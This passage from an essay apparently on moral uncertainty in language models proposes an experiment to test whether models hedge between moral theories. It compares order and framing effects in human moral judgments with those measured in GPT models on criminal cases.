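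The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Kilov and colleagues asked whether models list the right features, and MORPH-1K tests whether they keep listing the same ones. Neither measures how much weight a model gives each feature in reaching a verdict. But if the lists are as stable as they seem, many presentation effects probably arise after the model has identified the relevant features, when it weighs them or states its answer.

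### A test with stakes and credences

A better test of whether verdicts respond as hedging predicts would change a feature that only some moral theories count. It would also change the model's credences by giving it an argument for one of the theories, and compare both effects with the effect of option order. None of the studies discussed so far does this. Tennant and colleagues come closest, because their list of possible messages includes one that raises the stakes. But they report no results for that message, and their example, in which someone will get hurt, would raise the stakes under nearly every theory.

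We can adapt the charity dilemma. Leave out the sweatshops, and suppose the organizer once promised a friend not to shop at this store. The friend will never find out. A consequentialist then cares only about how much the supplies will help the guests, while a deontologist also objects to breaking the promise, and objects more if it was a solemn one. Let buying have a value of *a* under consequentialism and −*b* under deontology, let not buying have a value of 0 under both, and let *c* be the credence in consequentialism. Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness buys the supplies if

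*ca* > (1 − *c*)*b*,

so the verdict changes when *b* reaches *ca*/(1 − *c*). The table shows this switching point for some invented values.

| Credence in consequentialism | Switching point if buying is worth 10 | Switching point if buying is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 47 |

A researcher can't set *b* directly, but could write eight versions of the promise, from an offhand remark to a solemn vow, and find the version at which a model stops recommending the purchase. More guests or an argument for consequentialism should move that point towards the vow, while an argument for deontology should move it towards the offhand remark. The arguments have to be general, because one that mentioned the store or the event might change the facts of the case as well as the credences. An argument for deontology could say, for example, that a promise binds us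 even if breaking it harms nobody.

Two controls are useful. In the first, nobody has promised anything, so both theories favor buying. An argument about promises should then make no difference to a hedger, but it might still make a suggestible model more reluctant to buy. In the second, the user presents the argument but says they reject it. A hedger should still consider it on its merits, while a sycophantic model should side with the user.

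| Change | Maximizes expected choiceworthiness | Draws a theory by credence | Follows the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| More solemn promise | Stops buying at some point | Same odds | Little change |
| More guests | Stops only for a more solemn promise | Same odds | Little change |
| Argument that promises bind | Stops for a less solemn promise | Buys less often | Buys less often |
| Same argument, but nobody made a promise | No change | No change | May buy less often |
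| Same argument, but the user rejects it | Stops for a less solemn promise | Buys less often | Buys more often |
| Order of options swapped | No change | No change | No change |

An order bias would also move the switching point, so we can measure it in the same units as the moral effects. If an argument moves the point by three versions of the promise and swapping the options moves it by half a version, the model is responding mostly to moral considerations, with a slight order bias. If the sizes are reversed, it is responding mostly to presentation. Everything should be in a single message to avoid the recency effect, and each prompt needs enough reruns to show how much the answers vary by chance.

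The arguments are the least reliable part of the design. A model's training data probably included every standard argument for consequentialism many times, and a reasoner who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't be swayed by seeing it again. We would therefore learn very little if the arguments had no effect, but the predicted effect would be fairly good evidence of hedging if both controls also gave the expected results.

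The test can't rely on the stakes alone, because many single theories count both results and promises. A moderate deontologist who is certain of that view would break a casual promise to help 200 people but keep a solemn one, so a model that followed this theory would respond to the number of people and the solemnity of the promise exactly as a hedger would. But reading an argument that promises bind us should lead the model to give them more weight only if it was unsure about that to begin with.

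## Do human framing effects weaken the inference?

People also change their moral judgments when the order or wording of questions changes, and professional philosophers do so about as much as other academics. A model whose verdicts change with the order of the options might therefore still have moral principles and hedge between moral theories. But the human evidence doesn't show that the order-driven changes are themselves hedging.

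A defender of the hedging reading could object that we hold a language model to a standard that human experts fail if we infer from framing and order effects that it has no principles, or that it isn't really unsure about consequentialism. A philosopher may judge one case more harshly because of the case she read just before it, but we don't draw either conclusion about her.

### Order and wording in trolley cases

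Many studies of order effects in people use variants of the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied both the wording and the order of such dilemmas. According to Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, people were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when the question was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one. Everyone knew that five would live and one would die. Order affected the answers in a series with only one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded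 that the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) reports that order changes judgments only of acts that people normally accept, and only when the preceding case involves an act they reject. In the study's figures, as cited by Demaree-Cotton, 32% of people opposed diverting the trolley when the most acceptable case came first, and 68% when the least acceptable came first. Opposition to pushing the man hardly changed (76% and 80%). The study had only 25 people in each order, so these percentages are rough.

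### Philosophers are no steadier

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. In their second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to eliminate the effects in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

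All participants rated two trolley cases and then chose between two programs for dealing with a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people. The safe program saves 200 of them, and the risky one has a 1 in 4 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many would "be saved" and others read how many would "die".

| Measure | One form | Other form |
|---|---|---|
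| Badness of diverting the trolley, from 1 to 7 | 3.2 if Switch came first | 4.2 if it came second |
| People who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% if Switch came first | 45% if Push came first |
| Philosophers who chose the risky program | 79% with "die" | 32% with "saved" |
| Other academics who chose the risky program | 83% with "die" | 43% with "saved" |

People told to reflect spent roughly twice as long on the trolley cases, but this didn't detectably reduce either effect. Familiarity with the cases, self-reported expertise, and having had a stable opinion beforehand didn't detectably reduce them either. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, it was 42% and 52%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it gives no sign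 that ethicists are less affected by order.

"200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, which would make it reasonable to choose the safe program. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second disaster as on the first. Instead, people's second choices shifted toward the option that the first wording favored.

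### Do the principles change too?

The 2012 study suggested that order affects the principles philosophers endorse as well as their verdicts. If so, they aren't just applying stable principles imperfectly. After judging all the cases, participants said whether killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than, or the same as killing one person as a side effect. Answering "worse" endorses the doctrine of double effect, the usual explanation of why diverting the trolley might be acceptable when pushing the man isn't.

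*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases influenced answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that order influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose principles to rationalize those verdicts.

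This result bears on hedging more directly than the trolley ratings do, because the philosophers had all read the same cases by the time they answered and so had the same considerations to weigh. The study's design resembles the test proposed earlier, in which a model reads two descriptions of a case in either order before giving its verdict.

But the result didn't replicate. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when Push or a similar case came first. The earlier finding may still be correct, because the 2015 study left out the second pair of cases, which had produced the most dramatic figures, and tested only 66 philosophers under conditions close to the original ones. But the finding is weak evidence that order changes principles, whereas order affected verdicts in both studies.

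There is also some evidence that people's views about what is morally relevant are more stable than their verdicts. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about whether particular properties of a case were morally relevant. The models that listed much the same moral features with and without distractions may resemble people in this respect.

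### How large are the effects?

The best overall estimate of the effect of wording comes from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one, such as lives lost. In experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, or about 20 percentage points for a yes/no judgment on which people would otherwise split evenly.

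The true figure is probably smaller, because journals seem to have favored studies with large effects. When McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 estimates to stand in for the missing ones, the average fell to 0.22, or a gap of about 10 points.

Nearly half of the estimates in the meta-analysis come from the original disease problem, which asks people what program they would favor. Demaree-Cotton leaves that problem out of her own survey because choosing a program isn't the same as judging it morally right. The other scenarios in the meta-analysis, including modified versions of the disease problem, had an average effect of 0.46 before correction, so the effect doesn't depend on the original problem.

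### Are moral intuitions unreliable?

Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the meta-analysis, uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that we can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. If someone reaches opposite verdicts on the same act under two equivalent descriptions, at least one verdict must be wrong. He argues that this happens often enough to make moral intuitions unreliable, and that anyone who knows this needs independent support for them. His conclusion leaves open that moral beliefs can be justified with such support.

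Demaree-Cotton replies that framing makes intuitions unreliable only if it is sufficiently likely to determine them, rather than just influence them. In one experiment she discusses, participants read about a man who lies about a defective car to a stranger and to a friend. The lie to the friend was judged worse by 88% of those who read about the stranger first and 66% of those who read about the friend first. She infers from this 22-point gap that 78% of the judgments would have been the same in either order. The average across the studies she surveys is about 80%, which she thinks may be high enough for a belief to be justified until we find a reason against it.

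McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between two groups doesn't show how likely one person's judgment is to change. Suppose that 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under another. Perhaps 20% of people would change their minds, all in the same direction. But the percentages would be the same if everyone changed, with 60% going from approval to disapproval and 40% going the other way. So at least 20% of people would change their minds, which means that at most 80% would judge the act the same way under both wordings.

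Several frames may also act at once outside the laboratory. If three independent frames each had a 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did would be about 49%. Demaree-Cotton raises this problem herself but knew of no research on how frames combine. Even a small risk of error may be too much when a lot depends on the judgment. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) argues that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if it affected only a minority of them.

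Demaree-Cotton's 80% therefore looks too high as an estimate of how many judgments would stay the same, though she is right that the size of the effect matters. We can apply the human evidence to models without settling this dispute, which is about how far we can trust a judgment, while the question about hedging is about what produced it. If framing determines 20% of a person's judgments, those judgments don't result from hedging, however reliable the others are.

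### What the parallel gives a model

Suppose a philosopher is torn between consequentialism and deontology, and rates diverting the trolley 3 when she sees it first and 4 when she sees it after Push. We credit her with moral uncertainty because of how she argues, which objections change her mind, and whether she avoids options that one of the theories condemns strongly. The one-point difference isn't part of that evidence. If she learned that the order caused it, she would probably disown it rather than call it the weight she gives to deontology.

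Likewise, if a model's verdicts change with the order of the options, that doesn't show that it has no moral principles, since the same argument would rule out principles in most ethicists. We can still say that the part of its variability that follows the order is not hedging, because we say the same about the philosopher.

The parallel with humans doesn't show that a model has principles or that it hedges, either. Showing that takes separate evidence, such as the responsiveness tests in the last section. A model's statements about its principles are not enough, since even the philosophers who reported stable opinions beforehand showed order effects.

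The human effects also differ in kind from many of the effects in models. The trolley studies reverse the order of two cases, while most of the model tests reverse the order of two options within one case. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man has some reason to judge diverting the trolley more harshly, because we should treat similar cases alike. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the influence in the other direction was much weaker. In the 2015 study, seeing Switch first lowered the average badness rating of pushing only from 5.5 to 5.2. But no similar reason could justify changing a verdict when "reveal the secret" is listed before "keep it". The tendency to answer "no" to opposite questions, one of the largest effects in models, did not appear in people who answered the same dilemmas.

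### The same criminal cases for people and models

The human percentages are hard to compare with models' flip rates because the dilemmas, answer formats and types of order usually differ. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this problem in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases that 120 people had already judged. The people included judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people with no legal background.

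Each case has one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, in either order. The respondent then rates the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the conditions, the respondent also gives a rating after the first passage.

The order of the evidence should make no difference. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, the incriminating evidence multiplies them by 4, and the exonerating evidence halves them. The result is 2 to 1 whichever evidence comes first. But people and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last.

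| Respondent | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Effect of order | Effect of order with an earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The first three columns of figures are for respondents who gave only one rating. These are raw averages, and the mix of cases varied slightly between conditions. The order effect in GPT-5.2 is also smaller in the statistical tests that allow for this. So GPT-5.2 was steadier than the people on these cases, but GPT-4o was not.

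Bessis and colleagues also tried three other sets of instructions. Telling the models to act as legal experts did not reliably change the order effect. Telling them to reason carefully reduced it by 0.32 points in GPT-4o but had no reliable effect in GPT-5.2. Telling them to be ready to justify their rating increased it by 0.39 points in GPT-5.2, roughly doubling it. The models still had to reply with only a number, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they wrote out their reasoning first.

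The ratings concern whether the defendant committed the crime, not whether an act was wrong, so the study can't test hedging between moral theories directly. It does show that a model can have a smaller order effect than people on the same material, so we can't predict how large the effect will be in another model from the fact that people show it too.

### Asking the same respondent again

A researcher can't get a thousand independent answers by asking one philosopher about the trolley a thousand times, because the philosopher would remember earlier answers, try to be consistent, and get tired or bored. In the 2015 study, each participant rated each trolley case only once, so the order effect is a difference between groups. It doesn't show whether a particular philosopher who rated Switch as 4 would have rated it as 3 in the other order. Of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis, only 19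 contributed results from experiments in which the same people saw both wordings.

Every trial with a model can start in a new session. Bessis and colleagues ran 720 trials per model for each set of instructions and carried nothing over between them. They also repeated the baseline trials at a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1, and the average ratings for each case and condition were almost the same, so random sampling doesn't explain the order effect.

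Fresh sessions also rule out some explanations that remain possible for people. In earlier research on jurors, late evidence seemed to have more influence because people could recall it more easily. A juror could therefore weigh evidence soundly but forget some of it. A model that gives a single rating has the whole case in its prompt when it answers, and it doesn't get tired. It may still use some parts of a long prompt better than others, and Bessis and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the order of the evidence also changes each passage's position in the prompt.

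Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can also resolve an ambiguity that Demaree-Cotton had to leave open. A 20-point gap between groups could mean that everyone can be influenced on a fifth of their judgments, or that a fifth of people can be influenced on all of theirs. With a model, researchers can rerun each dilemma in both orders and see which verdicts change and by how much.
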